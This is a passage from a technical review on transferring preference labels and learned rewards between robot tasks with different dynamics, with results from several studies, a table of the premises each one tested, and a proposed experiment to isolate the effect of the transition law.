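*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, also from October 2026, uses "preference" differently, to mean a style from a fixed list, such as grasping an object low or high, or passing an obstacle closely or at a distance. Neither style is better, and the robot should use whichever one the user names. A label such as "grasp low" describes a single demonstration and doesn't rank it against another, so it requires no reward, and it doesn't matter whether the judge would compare partial returns or regret.

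The same model learns to recognise the styles and to carry them out. It then labels demonstrations, and a copy of it learns the target task from them. The 96.4% accuracy mentioned earlier is an average over five kinds of style. A general-purpose vision-language model without this training got 51.8%, about the same as guessing.

In simulation, the robot followed the requested style 83.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it was trained on the target task without labels. (The paper's abstract gives 84.8%, but the five results average 83.8%.) On a real robot, it followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40. Those trials used labels from picking up and placing objects for a bowl-pushing task, and labels from air hockey for billiards. The styles were thus still recognisable after a considerable change in how objects move.

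The researchers also shuffled the inferred labels among the target demonstrations. In a test with two styles at once, task success was almost the same with shuffled labels (91.9%) as with the original ones (90.6%). But with shuffled labels the robot followed both requested styles only 24.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% with the original ones. Since there were four combinations, 24.4% is no better than guessing. The researchers could not have detected this difference from task success alone.

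In their results for grasp height, the model labelled every target demonstration correctly. Yet the robot followed the request 90% of the time after training on the model's labels and 96% of the time after training on the true labels. Noise alone can therefore produce a gap of six percentage points.

A change of dynamics can still affect which style someone wants. A user might ask a robot to keep well away from a vase on a slippery floor, but not mind a closer path on a dry one. The model could recognise both paths correctly on either floor without being able to predict which one the user would choose.

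### Which premises the experiments tested

The five premises from earlier make these designs easier to compare. "Varied" in the table means that the tasks differed in that respect, and usually in several others too.

| Premise | PEARL | PrefO2O | Hopper to walker | Named styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The judge applies the same standard | Fixed, since a program judges both tasks | Not tested separately, since people label the source and a program checks the target | Roughly fixed by the judges' instructions | Fixed by the list of styles |
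| 2. States and actions correspond | Varied, with the same robot | Varied, sometimes with another robot | Varied, with a hand-made mapping | Varied, with other objects or tasks |
| 3. Rewards agree | Varied | Varied | Roughly fixed, since both should move forwards without falling | Does not apply |
| 4. Labels don't depend on the transition law, or the laws agree | Could not be tested | Could not be tested | Not tested separately | Could not be tested |
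| 5. The data covers what the target needs | Not tested separately | Varied somewhat with the choice of source tasks | Not tested separately | Fixed, since target demonstrations show every style |

The tests of PEARL and PrefO2O couldn't detect labels that became wrong only because the dynamics changed. In both, a program determined the correct target label by adding up the rewards in each segment. Such a label stays valid when only the dynamics change, so these tests can't show what would happen with judges who consider what comes after the segment.

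Collecting PrefO2O's source labels from people doesn't solve this problem. If a transferred label disagrees with the programmed reward, the match may be bad, or people may care about something the reward leaves out. To tell which, Wang and colleagues would also need to ask people about the target task.

### An experiment that changes only the transition law

Some experiments on learned rewards come closer to isolating the effect of the dynamics. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* trained policies on learned rewards in one maze and then in an unseen maze. Rewards that were closer to the true one in the first maze also led to better policies in the second. Villin and colleagues go further, using tasks that differ only in their transition laws and controlling how much those laws differ. In some of their sets of environments, every law reveals the same information about the reward,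 while in others the laws differ widely. But their data consists of demonstrations, so there are no preference labels to check.

They also tested reusing the expert's behaviour directly. When the sources were all about equally different, a policy copied from an expert under one law had a worst loss of 0.150 on unseen laws, compared with 0.182 for new policies trained on a reward learned under one law. Transferring a reward can therefore be worse than keeping the old policy, so an experiment on labels should include this comparison.

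A direct test of label transfer could work as follows:

1. Choose a simple task, such as driving the van, and make several versions that differ only in their transition law. One version should be identical to the source, and the others should range from slightly to very different.
2. Let people practise in the source version and compare pairs of clips. Then let them practise in a target version and compare the same clips again, choosing only clips that are possible in both. The clips are identical, so there is no correspondence to get wrong and the rewards inside them don't change.
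3. Include pairs whose end states change in value, since the two models of the judge make different predictions for them. In a deterministic task, pairs with the same start and end states can serve as a control.
4. Fit one reward to the source labels, one to new labels on clips from the target, and one to shuffled source labels. Train a new policy on each in the target, where it can collect its own data, so that good recorded behaviour can't make up for a bad reward. Compare these policies with the old policy and with one trained on the true reward.

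The group whose version stays the same shows how often people change their answers anyway. This could happen often, since Rajaram and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of about 25% between labelers. If people repeat 85% of their answers when the dynamics stay the same and 75% when they change, about 250 independent pairs in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. At five seconds per comparison, answering 250 pairs twice takes about 42 minutes, plus practice time.

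It would also be worth running the experiment with two programs as judges, one that adds up rewards and one that compares regret. The program that adds up rewards should never change its answers, so any change would reveal a mistake in the setup.

The experiment should measure both the accuracy of the learned reward and the policy's return, because the two measures can give different results. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that longer training made a learned reward for a small grid less accurate, as measured by EPIC. Longer training had harmed new policies trained on the learned reward for a simulated running robot, but it didn't harm those for the grid in the same way.

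Taken together, the answers and the policies would help to locate a failure:

| Do people keep their answers? | Policy from source labels | Policy from new target labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | Good | The labels and the reward both transfer |
| Yes | Bad | Good | The source clips lack transitions that matter in the target |
| No | Bad | Good | The source labels depended on the old dynamics |
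| No | Good | Good | The labels that became wrong do little harm |
| Yes or no | Bad | Bad | The reward model or the training algorithm is at fault |

One could test the explanation in the second row by adding source clips that show the missing transitions. If the policy then improves without any labels from the target task, the problem was coverage. For the third row, where more source clips of the same kind wouldn't help, one could ask people to compare only what happens inside each clip and see whether their answers become more stable.
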